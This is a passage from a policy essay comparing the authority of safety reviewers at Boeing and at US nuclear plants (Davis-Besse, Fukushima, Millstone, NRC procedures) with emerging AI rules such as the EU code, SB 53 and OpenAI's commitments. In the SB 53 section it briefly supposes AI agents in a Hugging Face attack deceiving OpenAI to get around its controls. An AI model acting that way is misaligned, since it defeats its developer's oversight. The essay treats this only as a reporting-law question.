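Some reviewers inside aircraft manufacturers have the authority of an outside regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to check every drawing, test and aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers to do part of this work on its behalf. At Boeing, for example, an engineer submits evidence that a part meets the regulations. A delegated reviewer, also a Boeing employee, checks the evidence against the regulations and approves it for the FAA, unless the FAA has kept that decision for itself. Other delegated reviewers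 inspect finished aircraft before delivery. If they refuse to sign, the company must fix the problem or take it to the FAA.

These reviewers have more formal authority than any safety tester at an AI company, but Boeing pays them and they work alongside its staff. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and drew attention to this arrangement. In both, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

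A committee of the US House of Representatives published its final report on the aircraft in September 2020. MCAS was originally supposed to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low-speed flight, allowed it to move part of the tail about four times as far, and let a single sensor's reading trigger it. Within hours of Boeing approving these changes internally, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who decided on pilot training agreed, believing MCAS was still the limited system they had heard about.

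The chief technical pilot seems to have learned of the extension only in November 2016, during a simulator session. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had then deceived the FAA's training staff. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to the system, because it wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

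In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. The House committee found that several delegated reviewers knew about the test, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In 2015, a delegated reviewer asked whether a single failed sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing kept the design.

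The FAA's training staff already had the authority to demand more training but did not know it was needed, so a stronger veto would not have helped them. The delegated reviewers knew more but had divided loyalties. An AI regulator could also be unaware that it needed to act if a late change to a model invalidated an earlier approval and nobody at the company reported the change.

### Pressure on reviewers after the crashes

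In August 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of $1.25 million over Boeing's treatment of delegated reviewers at its plant in South Carolina. The FAA (2020) alleged that managers had put undue pressure on the reviewers and that Boeing had structured the programme improperly. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), managers allegedly harassed reviewers to work faster and threatened to replace them. After one manager in the unit filed a report about undue pressure, Boeing allegedly retaliated by refusing to interview that person for a promotion. Reviewers elsewhere in the company had also described undue pressure in an internal survey.

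Congress ordered an independent panel of experts to examine the safety culture of Boeing and its delegated unit. The panel reported in February 2024, after reviewing more than 4,000 pages of documents and interviewing over 250 people. It found that senior managers and other employees had very different impressions of the company's safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the delegated unit so that reviewers, who had legal authority over aircraft, answered less directly to the managers whose work they checked. The panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but warned that the company could still retaliate against reviewers, particularly through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first.

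Something similar to the South Carolina case apparently happened at Boeing again while the panel was finishing its work. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (FAA, 2025). It found that a Boeing employee from outside the delegated unit had pressured a reviewer to sign off a 737 MAX to meet Boeing's delivery schedule, even though the reviewer had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

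The penalty also covered hundreds of breaches of Boeing's quality system, two aircraft that Boeing presented for certification when they were not airworthy, and actions connected with a January 2024 accident in which a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Michigan Public (2025) reports that investigators blamed the accident on lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and oversight, and on ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA.

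Boeing told Claims Journal (2025) that it was reviewing the proposed penalties and working to strengthen its safety culture. Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the payment became public only that September, when *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (Shepardson, 2026) reported the FAA's confirmation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated the company, had earlier called the fine inadequate because Boeing could absorb it as a cost of doing business. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority.

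The FAA didn't disclose in its announcement whether the reviewer gave in and signed, and the fine would look the same either way. A refusal would mean that the reviewer's authority was effective, and that somebody reported the pressure or the FAA discovered it. If the reviewer signed, that authority failed despite having the force of law.

Shepardson reports that in July 2026 the FAA said it would return to Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, citing months of data on consistent production quality. This makes it more important that delegated reviewers can refuse to sign when a delivery is due. Production data can show that the aircraft are better built, but not how Boeing would respond to a refusal.

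### What accident inquiries leave out

Inquiries are useful because they uncover details that statistics could hardly reveal. Without the commission's hearings, outsiders might know only that Thiokol recommended a launch and that the launch failed. The testimony shows that Thiokol first recommended against launching, that the burden of proof shifted during a telephone call, and that a manager one level below the programme office decided not to escalate the dispute to it.

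But the witnesses already knew how the flight had ended. After seven people had died, Lucas was certain that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and he may have been right. The commission and Vaughan also drew different conclusions from largely the same documents, so even a very full record leaves room for argument about motives. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* reproduces the board's complaint that investigations too often blame only the last step in a complex process.

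Inquiries also can't establish how often decisions made under the same pressures end safely. NASA managers had accepted O-ring damage and foam strikes on many flights that returned safely, and nobody held hearings about those decisions. Griffin's override in 2006 is unusual because it is well documented even though nothing went wrong.

Thiokol's engineers had a similar difficulty on the night before the launch, when they compared one flight with O-ring damage at 53°F with another at 75°F and the link with temperature looked doubtful. The pattern became visible after the accident, when investigators also counted the flights without damage. Only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had shown O-ring damage, whereas every colder launch had. To measure the danger of overriding a safety reviewer, researchers would likewise need to count the overrides that ended safely.

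## Nuclear plants: cases where safety met the production schedule

Nuclear inquiries also cover decisions that did not lead to an accident, though some came close. The schedule pressure in these cases comes mainly from the cost of buying electricity elsewhere while a reactor is idle. At Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, replacement power for a 42-day refuelling shutdown in 2000 cost about $23 million, or roughly $550,000 a day. That figure comes from *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

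### Who can stop a reactor

In the United States, the senior operator on shift can shut a reactor down without asking a manager. This operator works for the plant's owner but holds a personal licence from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Some conditions make a shutdown mandatory. At Davis-Besse, a leak in the pressure boundary (the steel vessel and pipes that contain the cooling water) required a shutdown within 36 hours.

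| Who | Works for | Authority | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior operator on shift | Plant owner | Shuts the reactor down at once | Can act only on problems that someone has noticed |
| Plant review committee | Plant owner | Examines safety questions and advises management | Members often have production duties too |
| Quality assurance staff | Plant owner | Audit work and can stop faulty work, with a legal right to independence from cost and schedule | Rely on the evidence they choose to check |
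| Resident inspector | NRC | Watches the plant daily and reports to a regional office | Cannot personally order a shutdown |
| NRC leadership | US government | Can order a shutdown | Needs legal grounds |

The NRC rarely uses its power to order an operating plant to shut down. By 2004 it had done so only once in its 28-year history, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

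Slow damage to a hidden part of a reactor may not set off an alarm, so somebody has to stop the reactor to look for it. At Davis-Besse, the owner and the NRC spent the autumn of 2001 negotiating when to shut down for that inspection.

### The inspection that Davis-Besse postponed

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large cracks around several nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle with such a crack could snap off and let cooling water escape at about 2,000 pounds per square inch. In an August bulletin, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify running longer without an inspection.

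*Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), a reply on behalf of the NRC's commissioners, quotes the agency's Inspector General as finding that the December 31 deadline had no scientific basis. Staff had chosen the date to give plants five months to prepare, and then struggled to explain why it was any safer than January 1. Reviewers' deadlines are easy to attack in this way because there is seldom evidence that any particular day matters.

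Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for March 31, 2002. It told the NRC that stopping sooner could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. Of the 12 reactors with known cracks or a high risk of them, all but Davis-Besse and one other planned to meet the deadline. The six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer all had cracked nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had cracks and leaks too.

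In September, NRC staff concluded that the plant would meet only one of five safety principles if it ran past December without an inspection. They later doubted that it would meet even that one. They drafted a shutdown order, which went to the commissioners on November 21. About a week later, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked if the company could do anything to make it unnecessary.

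The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor 7°F cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing". The staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after agreeing, the NRC learned that the operator would also have other duties.

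The NRC believed it couldn't base an order on the leak rule without direct proof of a leak, and nobody could get that proof without stopping the reactor. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had faced the same problem. The NRC therefore based its draft order on the possibility that the plant was hazardous. It had no guidance for such a decision, so it used its guidance on changes to plant licences.

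In estimating the risk of waiting, the NRC put the chance of a nozzle failure that let cooling water escape at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. The combined risk of core damage, which left out corrosion, was about 1 in 18,500 per year, more than five times the level at which the NRC would generally refuse a licence change. NRC officials argued that the higher risk would last only seven weeks. GAO replied that the NRC's own figure for those weeks, 1 in 200,000, was still ten times the limit in NRC guidance on temporarily relaxing plant requirements.

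### The hole in the vessel head

Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, 2002. In early March, a cracked nozzle tipped sideways while workers were repairing it. Sound steel would have held it in place. The workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple beneath deposits of boric acid, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. The acid had leaked through the crack and corroded the vessel's lid, known as the head.

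The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published in September 2002, puts the cavity's surface area at 20 to 30 square inches. The acid had eaten through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining was left, about three-eighths of an inch thick according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking, and it was not designed to hold back the pressure. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

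The NRC estimated in 2004 that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months before the head failed. FirstEnergy's original shutdown date was only six weeks later, so the head would probably have held until then.

FirstEnergy had missed a much earlier chance to find the damage. During the refuelling shutdown of April 2000, workers found rust-coloured boric acid on the head, a sign of corroding steel. After one day of cleaning, someone removed the equipment without consulting the engineer in charge. Crews moved the head, with some deposits still on it, back to the vessel that day as scheduled. A manager told the task force that the schedule had influenced the decision to leave the cleaning unfinished.

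The plant's reviewers didn't correct this. Quality assurance auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head thoroughly, but they relied on a written report and did not look at the head, the work or the videotapes. In the same year, the plant disbanded its independent safety engineering group and gave its duties to quality assurance. In 2001 the Nuclear Review Board noted that leaking reactor coolant was fouling the plant's air coolers, which the staff already knew. The plant's ombudsman apparently failed to process a concern about the incomplete cleaning.

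A FirstEnergy official said he had shown a resident inspector photographs of the rusty deposits. The inspector didn't remember them, and told GAO they would not have seemed significant at the time. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, and its inspectors assumed the company would clean the head before restarting.

More formal authority would have helped these reviewers very little, because they hadn't recognised the danger. However, the engineer in charge of the cleaning might have used a veto over the restart to get another day or two, and could then have found the damage.

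The plant's cost-cutting had also made the damage harder to find, much as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict. The plant deferred larger inspection openings above the head at least 11 times, mainly because of cost. Its engineering staff shrank from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. Crews had to clean boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and the plant came to treat this as routine maintenance.

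### Findings on the owner and the regulator

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to defer criminal prosecution (Department of Justice, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the later date. Prosecutors alleged, for example, that the company had claimed to inspect parts of the head that its engineers could not inspect. In separate trials in 2007 and 2008, juries convicted two of the three people charged and acquitted the third. The two-year shutdown and repairs cost far more than the penalties, about $640 million.

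The findings on the regulator are more disputed. In December 2002 the Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and had informally required "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would act. The commissioners unanimously rejected both conclusions. Meserve replied that the expert staff had all agreed the nozzles posed no significant safety concern before February 16, and that the cracks turned out to be as small as they had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by the corrosion that workers found later.

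GAO reported that some NRC staff had worried about letting the plant run, though none had told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off. GAO couldn't determine whether money had influenced the decision, because the NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its written reasons a year later, and the commissioners conceded that this was too late.

The commissioners were right to warn against hindsight, and FirstEnergy's false statements had deprived the staff of important facts. But an inspection was necessary because nobody knew the condition of the reactor head. The NRC asked whether the cracks it expected would hold for seven weeks, and gave too little thought to damage it didn't expect. It never issued the order to stop the reactor, but its power to do so had some effect, since FirstEnergy gave up its March date only when the order was in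 front of the commissioners.

According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the agency's senior managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. But the agency rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

### Fukushima's tsunami estimates

In 2002, Japanese government seismologists warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's Pacific coast. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, used this warning to estimate that water could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The plant's design allowed for only 5.7 metres, and four of its six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

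That July the engineers took the estimate to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, who postponed protective work and asked that an engineering society study the method. TEPCO gave the estimate to its regulator on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the site and disabled most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012, a commission appointed by parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and found that the regulators had let the industry put off safety measures. That year, Japan replaced the regulator with one outside the ministry. The criminal courts acquitted Muto, a former TEPCO executive, holding that the 2002 warning was not reliable enough to oblige TEPCO to shut down the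 plant. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2025.

TEPCO was reasonable to study a doubtful estimate further, but it ran the reactors without extra protection in the meantime, so the uncertainty again favoured production. A regulator that had seen the estimate in 2008 could have demanded temporary measures, such as watertight doors or generators on higher ground, without proving the estimate right.

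### Millstone and the safety-conscious workplace

In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed that crews at one reactor at the company's Millstone plant in Connecticut routinely moved all its fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. The plant's safety analysis did not cover this as a normal practice. Crews had also moved fuel sooner after shutdown than the licence allowed, which shortened the time the reactor was idle. Galatis pressed the company to deal with the problem, reported being harassed at work for doing so, and eventually went to the NRC, whose own staff had known about the practice for years.

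Galatis and a local campaign group petitioned the NRC in August 1995, and *Time* magazine put the case on its cover the following March. By the end of that month, all three Millstone reactors had shut down. The NRC found much wider problems and decided that none could restart without a vote of the commissioners. In October 1996 it ordered Northeast Utilities to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent group to oversee the plan. It fined the company $2.1 million in 1997. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did.

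Under the October order, the overseers checked whether employees were willing to raise concerns, whether managers resolved them, whether a second channel worked for people who didn't trust their manager, and whether the company dealt with retaliation. This gave managers who wanted a reactor running again an unusual incentive to protect the people who objected.

In May 1996, the NRC published a policy statement on what it calls a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Retaliation was already illegal, but the law mostly helps people after they have suffered it. The NRC's later guidance recommends training managers, offering alternative ways to raise concerns and surveying staff. The policy is not binding, but the agency can demand an explanation from a plant whose employees seem afraid to speak up.

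Davis-Besse had a programme of this kind in 2000, but its ombudsman apparently mishandled the concern about the unfinished cleaning. After the cavity was found, the NRC delayed the plant's restart, partly because of doubts about its safety culture, and then required annual outside assessments for five years. The NRC says it had reviewed 20 independent assessments by the time it was satisfied in 2009.

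### Differing professional opinions

The NRC also has a procedure for disagreement among its own staff. A reviewer who disagrees with a decision or an established staff position can file a differing professional opinion, normally after trying to settle the matter informally. A small panel of employees then investigates. None of them were involved in the decision, and the reviewer can suggest one of the members. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides in writing. The reviewer can then appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official.

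A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, lets a reviewer refuse to agree to a draft document and attach the reasons. Managers have to answer those reasons before they issue the document.

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a differing opinion, but this doesn't give them a veto. Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one in 2013, arguing that the reactors should stop until their owner showed that vital equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The reactors kept running while the NRC considered his opinion, which it rejected in 2014 and again on appeal. However, people who hadn't made the original decision investigated his objection, and he received written reasons that outsiders could read. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives its Safety Advisory Group no comparable right of appeal.

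### A deadline for the regulator

The NRC's reviewers now also work to fixed deadlines. Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, requires the NRC to set a limit of 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year for a decision on keeping an existing reactor running. The NRC can pause these deadlines only if the applicant fails to do its part.

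Fee caps are supposed to enforce these limits. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so once a review reaches the cap, the agency can't bill for further work. Under the order, the NRC must also cut staff, although licensing teams may grow. It must reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert body that advises the commissioners, to the minimum the law allows.

The order sets a deadline for a decision, not an approval, so a reviewer who still has doubts can recommend refusal. But a reviewer may be reluctant to refuse a whole reactor over one unanswered question that two more months might have settled. Applicants and reviewers will also have a reason to argue about who caused a delay.

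In October 2026, the NRC finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants can now use test data from government demonstration reactors, but must identify any differences that could affect safety. Later that month, the agency set schedules for hearings in which opponents challenge an application, aiming to finish most within about a year. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), these hearings will no longer be delayed until staff finish their technical review. This saves months, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions.

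In November the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant questions. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, saying it reflected the committee's mission. The agency has also been under schedule pressure in writing the rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that appeared in July, less than five months before the order's November 23 deadline for final rules.

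Supporters of the order argue that under the old system, regulators weighed the risks of nuclear power but not the harm of doing without it. According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. NRC chairman Ho Nieh called the order "the catalyst" for a year of faster work, which included 18 licence renewals, according to POWER Magazine. The agency reviewed the Robinson plant's renewal in less than 12 months, a record for its type.

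When Trump signed the order, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of the industry, argued that it would destroy the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely. Three weeks later, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had four years left in his term. Commissioners who can lose their jobs before their terms end may find it harder to support a reviewer who wants more time than a deadline allows.

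The approvals may be faster because reviewers waste less time or because they ask fewer questions, so the speed alone doesn't settle the argument. Any harm could also take a long time to appear. At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

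## Legal mandates in aviation, nuclear power and AI compared

Even under its new deadlines, the NRC can refuse to license a reactor, and nobody may run one without a licence. No American regulator has that power over AI models. The table compares the law in the three fields. Its last column covers promises OpenAI made to two state attorneys general.

| Question | US nuclear plants | US aircraft makers | EU code for AI | California's AI law | OpenAI's 2025 agreements |
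|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a reviewer exist? | Yes, quality assurance staff | Yes, if the company approves work for the FAA | Yes, someone must monitor risk | No particular post | Yes, a board committee |
| Must the reviewer be independent of cost and schedule? | Yes, in those words | Free from interference and conflicting duties | "Sufficient independence", given as an example | No | Must consider only OpenAI's mission |
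| Can work proceed without approval? | Not without a licence, or past a hold point | Not without a certificate | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Yes | The committee can halt a release |
| Is pressure on the reviewer an offence? | Retaliation is | Yes, if a supervisor interferes | No, but signatories promise a healthy risk culture | Retaliation is | No |
| Who enforces the rules? | NRC and Department of Labor | FAA | European Commission | State attorney general, and employees who sue | Attorneys general |

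None of the AI texts in the table gives a tester or team of testers a veto over a release. The power of OpenAI's board committee comes closest. In aviation and nuclear power, some internal reviewers can stop a particular step, but the regulator decides whether the aircraft or reactor may operate.

### Nuclear power: independence in writing

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, which date from 1970, require nuclear plant owners to have staff who check that safety equipment meets its specifications. The owner must set out these reviewers' authority in writing. The reviewers must report to a level of management that can give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", and must have direct access to the managers who can act on their findings.

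The rule lets the owner decide who reports to whom. An inspector must not be the person who did the work, but both may report to the same senior manager, who may have a restart date to meet.

An owner can also set hold points, where work stops until the owner's representative has inspected it and agreed to continue. This gives the representative a veto over one step, and an unfinished inspection blocks the work just as a refusal does. But the regulations don't require a hold point for every job, and the owner chooses the representative. The regulations do require tags, stamps or similar marks showing which inspections an item has passed, so that nobody skips one by accident. At an AI company, release software that blocks a model's publication until the tester approves it would prevent the same mistake.

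In an emergency, federal rules let nuclear plant staff depart from a licence condition to protect the public, but only if a licensed senior operator approves first.

Section 50.7 of the nuclear regulations forbids owners and contractors from punishing employees who report safety violations or refuse to break the rules. The NRC can fine the company, or suspend or revoke its licence. To get a job or lost pay back, an employee has to file a complaint with the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days. These protections help a reviewer who has noticed a problem, but they didn't help at Davis-Besse, where the auditors praised a cleaning job without inspecting it.

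European Union law leaves nuclear licensing to national regulators, which must be separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Britain has a rule that would suit AI reviewers well. Its standard licence conditions require each nuclear site to have a safety committee. The committee only advises, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell the regulator and give its reasons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, doesn't require the company to disclose that leadership has overruled its Safety Advisory Group.

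### Aviation: a signature with the law behind it

American aviation law combines an accountable executive inside the company with a veto outside it. Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations requires a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging the risk and checking that precautions work. In 2024, the FAA extended this requirement to companies that design and build aircraft. Safety managers monitor hazards and report to the accountable executive, so their authority under Part 5 is advisory.

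In aviation, the reviewer's veto comes from certification. A manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the regulations to get a type certificate, and each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. A delegated reviewer who refuses to sign can hold up a delivery because the law forbids flying an aircraft without a certificate. If Boeing disagrees, it has to convince the FAA, whereas an AI executive can usually overrule a tester without convincing anyone else.

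After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress also made it illegal for supervisors at companies that make large transport aircraft to interfere with these delegated reviewers. Under *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), a supervisor who does so faces a personal civil penalty, and the FAA can still act against the company. The provision remained in the U.S. Code in August 2026.

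The statute defines two kinds of interference. The first is "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the reviewer improperly. A supervisor who threatens to replace a slow reviewer is probably breaking the law, but one who mentions every morning that the customer is waiting may not be. The second is giving the reviewer duties that conflict with the review. An employee who must also meet a production target, for example, has a reason to approve even if nobody threatens them.

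A reviewer has to report interference to an office that the company designates. That office investigates and sends the FAA its findings, along with any mitigating factors. The FAA may therefore first learn of the interference from the company that employs the person who interfered.

The European Union's aviation regulator approves a manufacturer's design organisation as a whole. Engineers who did not produce a design check that it complies and sign on behalf of the company, whereas an American delegated reviewer acts for the FAA. European law mainly protects staff who report safety problems and, unlike the American statute, does not specifically address interference with reviewers.

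### Europe's code for AI

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models. Companies may comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) or by other methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety chapter may indicate what other countries will come to expect.

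A company that signs the code agrees to assign someone to own the risks, someone else to monitor them, a board committee or similar body to oversee the process, and an auditor or equivalent to report on whether the process is adequate. It can show that it has done this properly by following a suggested arrangement, in which the head of research or product can own the risks but the executive who monitors them must not be responsible for research or product. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is reportedly also its chief science officer. A company organized this way would need to give the monitoring role to a different executive or find another way to show that its division of duties works.

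The code also requires the board to ensure that the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. With more computers and colleagues, a tester who has four days to do three weeks' work may be able to finish in time. The protections for objectors are weaker, because the code mentions independence, open challenge to decisions and a ban on retaliation only as examples of a healthy risk culture.

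A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests might have missed. Formally, an unfinished assessment blocks Friday's launch, much as a missing signature would. But the company chooses who decides whether the risks are acceptable. If the tester who found the hospital flaw wants two more weeks, a senior manager could declare the risk acceptable on Thursday without breaching any right the tester has.

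The manager would have to defend that decision to the regulator. By the release date, the company must give the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the risk and describes how it decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators. These requirements don't oblige the company to mention that its own testers disagreed. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it first submits an interim version with the main justification. The AI Office doesn't have to approve either version before the company releases the model.

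### California: a company's promises become enforceable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use one extensively inside the company, and how internal governance ensures that these reviews happen. The law does not specify a reviewer or require sign-off.

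A company could write a reviewer's veto into its framework, and breaking that promise would then be illegal. But the company could also remove the veto later. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons, so it could remove the veto and launch a model before disclosing the change.

OpenAI puts its legal commitments and its broader ones in separate documents. It wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the European code, and says that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain points out that the newer document omits the duty to stop developing a model with critical capabilities and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging safeguards. If SB 53 covers only the newer document, California can't fine OpenAI for ignoring either provision.

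The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company covered. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce a finding against OpenAI.

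SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. This should end the practice of publishing safety results weeks after launch, at least for models above the computing threshold.

Incident reports come later and cover less. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. Most parts of the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European code covers more, and gives companies five days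 to report a serious cyberattack. That period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI took a week to discover its involvement in the Hugging Face attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

### Which reviewers California protects

The whistleblower section of SB 53 comes much closer to what safety reviewers need. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. Officers and directors don't receive reports in which they are accused.

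The burden of proof favors the reviewer. Once a reviewer shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the reviewer anyway. A court can also issue an order before the case ends, and must consider whether the dismissal will deter other reviewers from reporting. An early order helps a reviewer who has lost access to a model more than compensation two years later would.

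The tester with the hospital flaw might still fall outside this protection. "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that happens in one of a few specified ways. These include a model giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Attack code that a human hacker requests and then uses doesn't clearly fit either. The tester would be safer reporting that the company had broken its published framework, since the law also protects reports of such violations. Other Californian law protects employees who report illegal conduct more generally.

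A protected report doesn't delay a launch. If the tester writes to the attorney general on Wednesday, the company can still release the model on Friday. To intervene before then, the attorney general's office would need a legal basis and would have to act unusually fast.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill was too vague and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that both states require large developers to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risks and critical incidents. Because New York followed California so closely, its act is unlikely to give reviewers a veto.

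The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the act. The office will have broad power to write detailed rules and will share enforcement with the attorney general. Financial regulators are used to asking whether a bank's risk staff are independent of its traders. If the act allows it, the office might one day ask a similar question about AI testers.

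### The power to halt an OpenAI release

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the plan. They agreed not to in return for commitments that go further on releases than any of the AI laws above.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. That mission is to make sure very advanced AI benefits everyone. A director who follows this rule has to count everyone's losses, which would usually mean holding back the model with the 10% risk in the earlier worked example.

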